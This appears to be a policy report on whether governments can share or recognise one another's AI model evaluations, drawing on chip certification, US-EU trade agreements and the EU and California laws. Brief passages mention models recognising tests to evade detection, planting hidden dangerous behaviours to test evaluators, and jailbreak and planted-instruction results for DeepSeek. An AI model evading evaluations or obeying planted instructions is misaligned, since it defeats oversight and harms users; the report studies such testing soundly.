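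A weaker second test can be the better choice if it differs enough from the first. If the first test misses 30 percent of dangers, adding a quick check that misses 60 percent for unrelated reasons would leave 18 percent undetected (0.3 × 0.6). That is slightly better than adding a thorough test whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the first test's.

Nobody knows m or ρ for AI tests, because nobody has a full list of the dangers a model poses. The values of q and L are guesses too. The formula also assumes that a government acts on a warning and so prevents the whole loss, and it ignores false alarms, which could delay a safe model. The risk of giving one more institute a model with its safeguards off should also count against a second test.

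Governments may also disagree about which costs and benefits to count. If Britain pays for a second test that reveals a danger, every country benefits, but British officials may consider only the losses it prevents in Britain, and would then repeat too few tests. If the developer bears most of the cost, officials might repeat too many.

### How one missed flaw spread

Infineon, a German company, makes security chips for products such as identity cards, passports and computers. The chips hold secret keys that prove who a user is. In 2017 researchers revealed a flaw in the software that created RSA keys, a common type. The flaw let an attacker calculate the secret half of a key from the public half alone. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) traced the problem to chips made as early as 2012.

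Evaluators had examined these chips to a very high assurance level. BSI (2012) certified one of them, with the flawed software, at EAL6, and the worldwide Common Criteria arrangement recognised the assurance components up to EAL4. BSI (2015) certified the same chip and software again.

The card platform underlying Estonia's national identity card had a French certificate. In an update to that certificate, ANSSI (2015) cited BSI's certificate for the Infineon chip inside. A mistake in the German evaluation could therefore pass through the French certificate into Estonian cards. About 800,000 Estonian cards had a flaw that affected at least a billion chips worldwide, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

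A company that builds on a certified chip has to show only that it uses the chip as intended, so its laboratory doesn't evaluate the chip's security again. This saves a lot of work, but any flaw in the chip carries over to the product. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped the references among 5,394 Common Criteria certificates and found 77 other products that relied, directly or through another product, on a single chip certificate with the 2017 flaw. About a dozen components supported more than 10 percent of all certified products.

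A reference doesn't prove that the flaw spread. Janovsky and colleagues manually checked 245 references to widely used components and found that the referring product contained the whole component in 69 percent of cases. Some of those products may not have used the faulty function.

The affected countries also had trouble finding out which products to worry about. *sec-certs* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project, describes a notice that an Austrian company sent to EU governments in June 2017. The notice named two affected products, but not Estonia's, and mentioned the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia learned that its cards were affected only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use them to vote online. The Estonian Information System Authority said both the official warning system and the vendors had failed to alert it,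 and that it could act because researchers shared what they knew.

Many companies also run their services on the same frontier model. If every government relied on one test of that model, a danger the test missed could reach all those services. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could correct it for everyone at once, but it couldn't correct copies that people had downloaded.

### Did 80 evaluations really miss the same flaw?

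*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described another flaw, in a different part of Infineon's software. It showed that someone with a few minutes' access to a device, special equipment and considerable skill could extract a secret key and make a working copy of the device. According to the paper, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations.

That number is roughly right as a count of certificates. The paper's chart adds up to 77 and the tables in its appendix to 83. But those certificates were all affected only if every version of the software had the flaw. Roche carried out the full attack on two products and found strong signs of the same weakness in two others. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its security chips were vulnerable, though it developed a fix.

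These were also far from 80 independent attempts to find the flaw. BSI issued all but two of the certificates, and many were renewals for the same chip. *sec-certs* notes that the same laboratory usually does a product's later evaluations. If 80 independent evaluations each had a 90 percent chance of missing the flaw, all 80 would miss it only about one time in 4,600. So either the evaluators shared a blind spot, or their methods had almost no chance of finding the flaw.

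This case makes evaluations look worse than they are, because the flaw Roche found is known for going undetected through so many of them. Evaluators presumably caught other flaws before the chips went on sale, but the public seldom hears about those.

The chip that BSI certified in 2012 and 2015 had both flaws. BSI certified it again in 2020, three years after the first flaw became public, and the evaluators still missed the second. By late 2024 BSI had issued new certificates for three Infineon chips with corrected software and was still analysing other products, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Most of the vulnerable chips already in use can't receive the correction.

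If France had insisted on evaluating the Infineon chip itself, it might not have found the 2017 flaw either. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), an opinion piece on the website of the security company RSA, argued that the evaluation never covered the security of the shortcut Infineon used to find prime numbers. Another laboratory that accepted the same limits would also have left the shortcut unexamined. But anyone who studied the keys the chips produced could recognise the flaw from a statistical pattern. Europe's wider review of the 737 MAX likewise found a wiring risk that the original certification had missed.

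### When the maker chooses the laboratory

A manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped found security economics, argued in 2001 that manufacturers would look for the laboratory that gave them the least trouble. A strict laboratory risks losing customers, while most of the harm from a missed flaw falls on users, who didn't choose the laboratory. *sec-certs* makes a similar argument and adds that laboratories keep much of their work confidential, so outsiders can't repeat it.

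Mutual recognition could make flaws more likely to be missed. A manufacturer that would otherwise have to satisfy a laboratory in each country, including the strictest, can instead pick the most lenient laboratory in any member country and use its certificate everywhere. Common Criteria members try to prevent this by having national certification bodies monitor the laboratories and by assessing one another's certification bodies.

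National schemes still differ in strictness. Germany and the Netherlands require makers of layered products, such as a card built on a certified chip, to have the oldest certificate re-evaluated every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 1 percent of Dutch smart-card certificates broke this limit, compared with 23 percent of German ones. In Spain, only 43 percent of products met it. Some of the missing re-evaluations may have been done but not published. A manufacturer with an ageing chip could exploit the difference, but the study doesn't show that any did.

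A manufacturer can also make the evaluation easier by limiting what it covers. *sec-certs* mentions a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers couldn't connect anything malicious to its local network.

Government institutes depend on developers for access to their models, though not for fees. If governments recognised one another's results while access remained voluntary, a developer could go to the most lenient institute and present that institute's report everywhere. An institute that wanted to keep its access might hesitate to publish a damaging result. Private evaluators hired by developers depend on them for both access and fees.

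Governments could reduce both problems by choosing the evaluator themselves and paying from a fund that all developers contribute to. They could also repeat a random sample of tests. An evaluator that knows another team will repeat one in five of its tests, but not which ones, has a reason to be careful with all of them. The formula omits this benefit because it counts only the dangers that the second test itself finds.

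### Which AI tests are worth repeating?

Another team can repeat an AI test exactly or design its own. An exact repeat needs few resources and is good at catching mistakes, such as the fault that three institutes found in their 2024 maths test. It is much less useful for finding a danger that the original test couldn't have revealed.

| Why the first test missed the danger | What might reveal it |
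|---|---|
| Bad luck in a small number of runs | More runs by the same institute |
| A fault in the testing software | Another team running the same test |
| Weak prompts or tools | Another team developing its own |
| An AI grader that was too lenient | Human graders or a different AI grader |
| The model recognised the test | A different test environment |
| Nobody thought to look for the danger | Open-ended exploration |

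Institutes may share a blind spot if they all work from the developers' lists of risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their policies tended to concentrate on familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The study assessed written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice. If two institutes test only those familiar categories, both will miss a danger outside them, however different their tests are.

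The institutes could estimate m and ρ by training some models to have hidden dangerous behaviours and asking two teams to find them. Suppose there are 20 such models, each team misses the behaviour in six, and four of those six are the same. Each team's miss rate is 30 percent, and both miss 20 percent. The correlation is then:

(0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21 ≈ 0.52

Twenty models would give only a rough estimate, and behaviours that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Even so, the exercise would give governments some evidence of whether a second team adds anything.

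### Would it be better to divide the work?

Institutes could instead divide the risks among themselves. For example, the British institute might test all models for biological dangers and the American one for hacking, and each would accept the other's results.

Suppose each institute takes a month to test either subject and misses 30 percent of dangers, and the two institutes' misses have a correlation of 0.5. The table compares the arrangements, using made-up figures for the quick check.

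| Arrangement | Total work | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One institute tests both subjects | 2 months | 30% |
| Each institute tests one subject | 2 months | 30% |
| Both institutes test both subjects | 4 months | 19.5% |
| Each spends two months on one subject | 4 months | Depends on what the extra month adds |
| Each leads on one subject and spends half a month checking the other | 3 months | 18% if the misses are unrelated |

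Dividing the subjects is therefore no safer than full recognition unless the institutes use the time they save to test more deeply. It is safer than full repetition only if a second month of testing by the same specialists brings their miss rate below 19.5 percent. That is plausible in biology, where an institute may need months to build good tasks and recruit people with the right clearance. It is less plausible for attacks on safeguards, where a new team often has ideas that the first team lacked.

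Dividing the tests between institutes would also mean that fewer of them had to build secure facilities for each kind of test, and it would give them a reason to cooperate, since each would need the other's results. But if a danger involves both fields, such as a model using its hacking skills to steal restricted biological data, each institute might assume that the other had tested for it. An institute that stopped testing biology would also gradually lose the staff who could judge a foreign report on it.

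Having one institute lead and another run a smaller check looks like the best of these arrangements. The 18 percent figure is optimistic because the two teams' misses are probably somewhat correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure would be about 22.5 percent, still well below 30 percent, and the arrangement would take a month less work than full repetition. The checking team would have to design its own tasks and tools, and it should have some time to look for dangers outside the agreed list.

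Governments could accept the lead institute's results on fixed question sets and repeat those tests only occasionally. They would do better to spend their checking time attacking biological safeguards and looking for deception, where a missed danger could do serious harm and a second team is likely to try something different.

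## Why do governments refuse or withdraw recognition?

Two institutes can divide the work of testing AI models only if both governments allow it. In product safety, some governments refused recognition because their regulators doubted the foreign inspectors. Others withdrew it for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the testing.

### One agreement, six sectors

The United States and the European Union agreed the same general terms for six kinds of product, but the results varied greatly by product. The two sides finished negotiating in June 1997, signed in May 1998 and began to apply the agreement that December. The European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) has a short general part and an annex for each sector. The annex on medical devices is about 65 pages long, and the one on recreational boats is nine.

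| Sector | What each side was meant to accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Tests and certificates from the other side's private bodies | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other) | The same | Worked |
| Recreational craft | Assessments of boats | Worked |
| Electrical safety | Laboratories that the other side's authorities had assessed | Never worked; the EU suspended its part in 2003 |
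| Medical devices | Factory inspections and some product reviews | Never got beyond the trial period |
| Drug manufacturing | Factory inspections | Failed at first, revived from 2017 |

Mutual recognition was easy for radios partly because the FCC was already giving up the work of certifying them. In 1998 it began letting private bodies certify equipment so that its own staff could concentrate on enforcement, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026). Once an American company could certify a radio in place of the FCC, letting a German company do so was a fairly small step. By May 2025 the FCC recognised 39 certification bodies, eight of them in the European Union. NIST still handles the American side of the agreement for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility.

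Boats were easier still. American boatbuilders certify their own boats under Coast Guard rules, so no American agency had to give up an inspection.

The electrical safety annex failed because of one agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA requires employers to use electrical products that a laboratory it recognises has tested and certified. Under the annex, it was supposed to rely on European authorities to visit and assess the laboratories in their own countries. The EU's member governments complained that OSHA would not do this, and that European laboratories therefore couldn't get recognition. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) suspended the EU's side of the annex after "numerous consultations" had failed.

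The European Commission later went further, asking OSHA to let manufacturers of some electrical products declare their own products safe, as they could in Europe, where officials check products after they go on sale. OSHA was unlikely to agree, since it wouldn't even rely on European governments to check laboratories. OSHA (2010) had asked for public comments on the idea in October 2008. It refused in December 2010, and its head, David Michaels, called the existing system reliable and cost-effective, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*.

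### Why the medical device annex never started

In Europe, private companies assess most medical devices that need outside approval, whereas in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this itself. The annex would have let European companies inspect factories for the FDA and review some low- and medium-risk products.

The US and EU gave themselves three years to build confidence in each other's assessors. By December 2001, neither was ready to list any, according to the FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report written with European officials. They extended the trial by 24 months. Over the next year, the FDA carried out six joint audits with European assessors, and one British company did two inspections on its own. The FDA also confirmed that two European companies met its criteria. But the annex couldn't start until each side had a "substantial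 number" of approved assessors. In September 2002, almost four years into the trial, officials were still meeting to discuss what Europe expected of American assessors, and the annex never came into operation.

MD+DI, a trade magazine for device makers, reported during the 1997 talks that many FDA staff privately disagreed with the agency's public support for the device annex. Consumer groups also objected. TACD, a forum of American and European consumer organisations, said in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that it was unacceptable to shift an American regulator's duties to private companies in another country. It also warned that tying two systems together could make it harder for either side to raise its standards later. The device annex never operated, so nobody knows whether it would have made patients less safe.

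### How drug inspections came back

Drug factories were even more contentious in the negotiations. MD+DI reported that the two sides missed a signing ceremony planned for May 1997, and that most of the remaining disagreements were about drugs. FDA (1998) then issued rules to implement the drug annex, which covered reports from inspections of how factories make medicines and left each side to decide which medicines to approve. Even so, the annex's three-year trial ended without the two sides relying on each other's inspections.

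The United States and the EU tried again over a decade later. A 2012 American law made it easier for the FDA to use foreign inspections, and from 2014 FDA staff watched European inspectorates audit one another. The two sides signed a revised annex in March 2017. That November the FDA began to rely on inspectors from eight EU countries, and it added others as it finished assessing them. In July 2019 it added the last of the 28 member countries, which then included Britain. European importers could then also stop retesting each batch of medicine from the United States.

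The FDA had a practical reason to persist. Much of the American drug supply comes from India and China, and an inspector who doesn't have to visit a factory in Germany can visit one in those countries instead. The revised arrangement also required less of the FDA than the device annex had, because the inspectors worked for governments and the FDA could accept France's inspectors before Slovakia's.

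AI institutes are more like the FDA than the FCC, because their own staff do much of the testing. The drug arrangement suggests that the institutes could recognise one another gradually, starting with those whose work they have already observed.

### Why the FCC dropped Chinese laboratories

The FCC's dispute with Chinese laboratories began over their ownership. In May 2025, the FCC adopted a rule against recognising laboratories, certifiers and accreditation bodies that certain "prohibited entities" own, control or direct (FCC, 2025). These entities include governments that the United States calls foreign adversaries and companies on several federal security lists. A 10 percent stake is enough to count as ownership. The FCC expected the paperwork to cost the 706 bodies it recognised no more than $800,000 a year in total, according to Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should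 Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025).

By the end of April 2026, the FCC had withdrawn, refused or let lapse its recognition of 23 laboratories. KSIGN (Guangdong) Testing appears twice on the FCC's list, so there may be fewer than 23 separate companies. Several of the others were joint ventures between a Chinese inspection group and Western testing companies, such as UL and TÜV Rheinland.

Accreditation couldn't protect these laboratories because, as the FCC noted, accreditation bodies don't consider national security.

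On 30 April 2026, the FCC adopted some new rules and proposed others. Only the proposed rules would have closed the American market to most Chinese laboratories.

| Date | Status | Effect on laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Adopted | Those with prohibited owners lose recognition |
| 30 April 2026 | Adopted | Those in the United States and countries with reciprocal agreements get faster reviews of new technology |
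| 30 April 2026 | Proposed | All those in countries without such agreements would lose recognition |
| 29 October 2026 | Adopted | The proposed ban takes effect in December 2028 |

The faster reviews were a modest reward. New kinds of equipment often need an extra check by FCC staff, which typically takes two to six weeks. The FCC estimated that shortening this check would save applicants about $770,000 a year. The rules adopted in April also require laboratories to disclose where their staff work and set up a confidential channel for reporting suspected fraud.

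The proposed ban was far more important. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said more than 75 percent of testing took place in countries that had refused to treat American laboratories reciprocally. Figures for 2024 from Sporton, a testing company, suggest the share was even higher. American laboratories tested 3.6 percent of new devices and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested 12.5 percent, which leaves about 84 percent for laboratories elsewhere.

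### Was the ban about bad testing?

In May 2025, the FCC considered withdrawing recognition from every laboratory in countries without an agreement, but decided to wait because its rule on laboratory ownership already reduced the security risk. It reopened the question less than a year later and gave several reasons. Laboratories see new products months before they go on sale, so they could pass designs to competitors. American courts can't easily reach a company in China. Manufacturers also had little reason to use American laboratories, and some countries wouldn't accept those laboratories' results in return.

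The evidence for these reasons varies. The FCC cited a report that Apple executives were surprised in 2018 by how quickly Chinese companies had copied the iPhone's face recognition. The report doesn't blame a test laboratory, and the copiers could have worked from a phone they bought. The FCC's concern about enforcement had a firmer basis, because the agency had proposed the maximum fine for a Chinese doorbell maker that gave false information in its application. The Consumer Product Safety Commission shared this concern, and in January 2026 it also withdrew its acceptance of some Chinese laboratories, saying it couldn't rely on paperwork alone in countries without the rule of law.

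Several companies and trade groups had already told the FCC that it could target bad laboratories without banning whole countries. The Consumer Technology Association wanted it to focus on the testing itself and on checking products already on sale. One certifier, CKC, suggested trying to negotiate an agreement with China first. The FCC also asked whether a fee, perhaps $20,000 per application, would be a better way to move testing out of countries without agreements.

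Chinese analysts objected mainly on economic grounds. *US FCC plan to bar Chinese testing labs* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported warnings that manufacturers might have to move testing abroad. After the vote, *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026) reported that other analysts expected disruption to supply chains, including American ones.

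The objection about cost seems strong, because the laboratories that will remain eligible tested only about 16 percent of new devices in 2024 and would have to do roughly six times as much work to test them all. The two-year delay gives these laboratories time to expand and China time to offer an agreement. Carr defended the ban by arguing that Chinese laboratories could let insecure equipment into the country or steal intellectual property, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

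The FCC could do this fairly easily because it had accepted Chinese results without a treaty. Its mutual recognition agreements let the United States challenge a foreign certifier's competence, but through a set procedure. Laboratories that rely on one-sided acceptance have less protection when the politics change.

### Threatening to withdraw approval of Canadian aircraft

A government may threaten to ignore a formal agreement it has made. On 29 January 2026, President Donald Trump announced on social media that the United States was withdrawing its approval of Bombardier's Global Express business jets and all other aircraft made in Canada. He said the withdrawal would last until Canada certified four models from Gulfstream, an American competitor, and threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft.

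The United States and Canada have an aviation safety agreement much like the one between the FAA and EASA. Canada was supposed to review the Gulfstreams itself, and the agreement set no deadline for approving them. American law allows the FAA to revoke a certificate when safety requires it, but Trump's complaint was about market access, and a slow foreign review doesn't make an aircraft unsafe.

A White House official soon told reporters that Trump hadn't meant aircraft already in service, and Canadian-built aircraft kept flying in the United States. Grounding them would have hurt American airlines and owners as well as Bombardier.

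The episode still shows that, under arrangements of this kind, outsiders can't easily tell whether a regulator is taking a long time over a difficult safety question or protecting a domestic company. If a government suspects protection, it may retaliate against products whose safety nobody has questioned. Governments could use AI evaluations in the same way, for instance by withholding recognition of a British test until Britain dropped a tax on American technology companies.

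### The country that hosts the developer

Canadian officials can examine any American aircraft that someone wants to sell in Canada, and Chinese engineers can buy an American radio in a shop. But to examine an unreleased AI model, a foreign institute needs the developer's permission and, increasingly, the approval of the developer's government.

According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the American government began deciding in July 2026 which companies and organisations could use the newest AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases.

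In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting of the request, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. An American official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was already the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

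This probably explains why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had limited the model to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the government to give foreign partners access. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

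The American reason is understandable. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, a government may want to fix its own systems before more people get access. But British systems may have the same flaws, and Britain would learn of them later. Even a temporary request could prevent a British test before release, if the American review lasted until release day. AISI might then have only the public version to test, with the safeguards on.

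On 11 October, a few weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it and that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested Mythos 5.2.

The reversal restored Britain's access but didn't give it a right to that access. The American government made and dropped the original request without a new law, so it could make another before the next release. AISI would find it hard to take on half of a shared testing programme on those terms, because it might recruit specialists and build a secure facility, then learn a week before a test that it wouldn't get the model.

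Recognition also requires more trust when a government can't get access to the product to test it. EASA relies on the FAA but can still examine a Boeing aircraft itself, as it did after the 737 MAX crashes. If Britain could see only an American report on a model, it would have to trust the report or go without one. American officials would have less reason to be careful if they knew nobody abroad could check their work.

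Importing governments have some leverage. If the US government told a developer not to give the European Union the access that EU law lets it demand, the developer would have to disobey one of them. That might discourage both governments from pressing too hard, or it might lead the developer to keep its best models out of Europe.

### Secret tests

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement may ignore a certificate when they want to use a product to protect classified information. The tests themselves are usually not secret, but some AI tests use secret questions that even friendly governments may be unable to share with each other.

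Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. From 2024, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, to test whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear information. The agency's experts knew which answers would really help a bomb maker, and most of that knowledge is classified. An Anthropic employee without clearance couldn't judge whether the test was any good, and neither could most foreign officials.

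American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. The government needs a formal agreement to share it with another country. Britain has had a broad agreement since 1958, but most members of the International Network have nothing comparable.

Governments that share secrets also usually forbid the recipient to pass them on. If CAISI gave AISI a set of classified tasks, AISI would need American permission to show them to the EU AI Office. The ten members of the Network form 45 pairs, and each pair might need its own rules about what it could exchange. Accreditation bodies created a worldwide arrangement to avoid needing separate rules for each pair.

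In the nuclear work, Anthropic and the agency also built something easier to share, a filter that distinguishes dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in early tests. The agency's experts supplied a list of warning signs and didn't have to hand over weapon designs. Governments could similarly write unclassified test tasks that need the same skills as the secret ones. They would first have to check that models that do well on one set also do well on the other. Foreign officials would have to take that check on trust, but they could run the unclassified tasks themselves.

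### American and Chinese evaluations

The United States and China test each other's models mostly to learn about a rival. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

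These findings are useful, and anyone who downloads the models can try to repeat them. But the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's official tasks include evaluating "adversary" AI systems and protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. A Chinese regulator could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would publish an equally damaging report about an American model, as could an American regulator about a Chinese body and a Chinese model.

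Chinese organisations also test American models. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, publishes risk scores for models from both countries. It can test the American models only as they are sold, with their safeguards on. CAISI can download Chinese models and modify them freely, so it can learn much more about DeepSeek than a Chinese tester can about Claude. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models' weights, CAISI would lose this advantage.

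Some organisations work in both product testing and AI evaluation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, runs safety tests for AI models, and two of its laboratories are among those the FCC no longer recognises. If the American government won't accept CAICT's measurements of a phone, which another laboratory can check in a day, it seems unlikely to accept CAICT's judgement that a model isn't deceptive.

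For now, this does American developers little harm, because they have no Chinese approval that an American test could replace. A shared test would be more useful for persuading each government that the other's models weren't about to cause a disaster. That would require something closer to arms control inspections than to a trade agreement, because each side would expect the other to hide its most capable models.

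### Can rivals belong to the same arrangement?

The Common Criteria recognition arrangement suggests that governments with poor relations can sometimes recognize each other's test results. India and Pakistan both belong to it, as do Greece and Turkey. Israel is also a member, alongside Malaysia and Indonesia, neither of which has diplomatic relations with it. These governments have kept the arrangement going through years of disputes over other matters, and in one case through armed conflict.

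India and Pakistan, like Greece and Turkey, can belong to the same recognition arrangement partly because it requires little of them. Pakistan only accepts certificates and doesn't issue any, so India has never had to rely on a Pakistani evaluation. Turkey does issue certificates, but Greece usually has to recognise them only for fairly shallow examinations.

Members that issue certificates have more obligations, because they have to staff a certification body and let foreign specialists observe its work. A government worried about spying may find these visits harder to accept than other members' certificates.

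China and Russia have not joined the arrangement. China has adopted the criteria as a national standard, but uses its own laboratories and certificates. To issue certificates that other members recognised, it would have to open its certification body to foreign assessors, possibly including Americans. It would also have to recognise certificates from a scheme run by the US National Security Agency. The arrangement has therefore lasted among governments that distrust their neighbours, but it hasn't been tested by distrust between the US and China, which develop most of the leading AI models.

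An AI arrangement on similar terms could include rivals if it covered only published tests, let members ignore any result on security grounds, and let countries accept results without offering their own. Its members would give up very little, but they would still have to test for themselves whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid.

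## Which rules and proposals would let one AI evaluation count in several jurisdictions?

The European Union and California both have laws on frontier models, but neither requires its officials to accept another government's evaluation of a model. European rules let a developer use a foreign company's test as evidence, and California has a procedure for accepting federal rules in place of its own, but only for incident reports. Several companies and researchers have proposed going further.

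### Does the EU's recognition clause cover frontier models?

The AI Act covers foreign assessors in *Article 39* (European Commission). If the EU had an agreement with Canada, for example, a Canadian company might be allowed to assess a face-recognition system for the European market, provided the company met the Act's requirements or ensured an equivalent level of compliance.

The clause doesn't cover general-purpose models, because it belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and general-purpose models have a separate chapter. The Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 39* includes the Act's definition of conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets that chapter's requirements. A frontier model doesn't need a conformity certificate before it goes on sale, so a foreign body has none to issue. A foreign body might assess a high-risk product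 built on a frontier model, but that wouldn't replace an evaluation of the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules for the Commission's own evaluations of general-purpose models. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights, and can make the developer switch off logging that would record the Commission's work. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their information security and any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

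These rules neither provide for foreign evaluations nor exclude them. The Commission might be able to appoint an expert from Britain's AISI. But AISI gained its experience by working with developers, and any contracts it signed to get access could count against the appointment.

A foreign test could also make a European one unnecessary, because insufficient information is one of the grounds for an evaluation under the European Commission's *Article 92*. If the developer's file included a thorough report from CAISI, the American institute, the AI Office might decide that it had enough information. But the developer would have no right to that decision, and the Office could still test the model to investigate a systemic risk.

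### What the European code accepts from outside evaluators

Most of the detail on testing is in the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and good information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets they see.

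None of these qualifications depends on where the evaluator is based. A developer could therefore hire one American company and send its report to the AI Office. California requires developers to describe the role of any outside evaluators when they release a model, so the developer could cite the same work there. This is probably the closest current law comes to letting one evaluation count twice. But neither government has agreed to be bound by the evaluator's findings, and the AI Office can reach a different conclusion.

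A developer can go ahead without an outside evaluation if it has looked for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The code also waives outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe or safer than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also have no reason to expect that it could cause harm in a materially different way. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship rarely would. A British official who wanted to rely on European compliance would therefore have to check whether anyone outside the company had tested that model.

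The AI Office may not see every test result either. Developers must give it their safety report without redactions, except those required by national security law. For example, if CAISI tested a model with classified questions about nuclear weapons, American law might prevent European officials from seeing the results.

Even for ordinary tests, the developer has to include only five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, unless the Office asks for more. If the evaluator had marked one answer in ten wrongly, five samples would have about a 41 percent chance of including a mistake. The samples show the kind of test, but officials who wanted to rely on the score would need to request many more.

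### Which duty can federal rules satisfy in California?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. All frontier developers must publish a report before they deploy a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The law doesn't require independent testing, and legislators left out the annual outside audits that an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required.

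The law lets developers follow equivalent federal rules for only one of these duties, reporting critical safety incidents. Under the wording reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a developer normally has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, even if that standard doesn't require a report to California.

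If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it also violates California law. This applies even if the standard is a federal guidance document that would otherwise be voluntary. The agency must withdraw the designation if the federal standard is no longer equivalent.

Foreign rules don't satisfy California's incident-reporting requirement. The European code also requires incident reports, with deadlines as short as two days for serious damage to critical infrastructure, but a developer that had reported an incident to the AI Office would still have to report it to California if it met the state's definition.

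The EU could still adapt California's procedure to cover evaluations. It could designate certain CAISI tests as equivalent to its own, let developers choose to rely on them, and withdraw the designation if CAISI's methods became weaker. A developer that misled CAISI during a designated test would then also break European law.

OpenAI had asked California for much broader recognition. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it proposed that the state treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. But a signature shows only what a developer has promised, and CAISI might never have tested that developer's latest model.

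### What else have companies and researchers proposed?

Anthropic raised the idea of mutual recognition early, in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It called for outside testing of frontier systems and hoped this would help countries develop shared standards and experiment with mutual recognition agreements. It wanted the tests to apply only to models that needed the most computing power, and to be light enough not to disadvantage small companies.

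Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, makes a more specific proposal. Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and to make this testing compulsory. It also wants them to agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators. Governments could then recognise credible assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent".

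Microsoft's condition is stricter than the one for radios, which an American laboratory can test for Japan even though the two countries' requirements differ. Suppose Britain and the EU use the same hacking test but require extra safeguards at different scores. Under Microsoft's wording, they might have no duty to recognise each other's assessments, because their requirements aren't equivalent. They could still share the data if the condition applied only to methods.

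All three companies would benefit from fewer tests, but their proposals differ in what the companies would give up. OpenAI's proposal would have replaced state duties with commitments that developers might make anyway. Microsoft's would first add a compulsory government test and then limit how often other governments repeated it. A company that already expects compulsory testing has good reason to ask for recognition at the same time. Governments would also need to decide whether developers could choose whose test counted.

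*Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), sorts possible joint activities between AISI and the AI Office into four levels, from close collaboration to complete separation. It lists "Mutually recognise evaluation results" under close collaboration but doesn't explain how recognition would work. It recommends close collaboration mainly when the information isn't very sensitive, and suggests keeping tests that involve sensitive information or special access separate. Mutual recognition would then exclude many of the tests that governments most want before a release.

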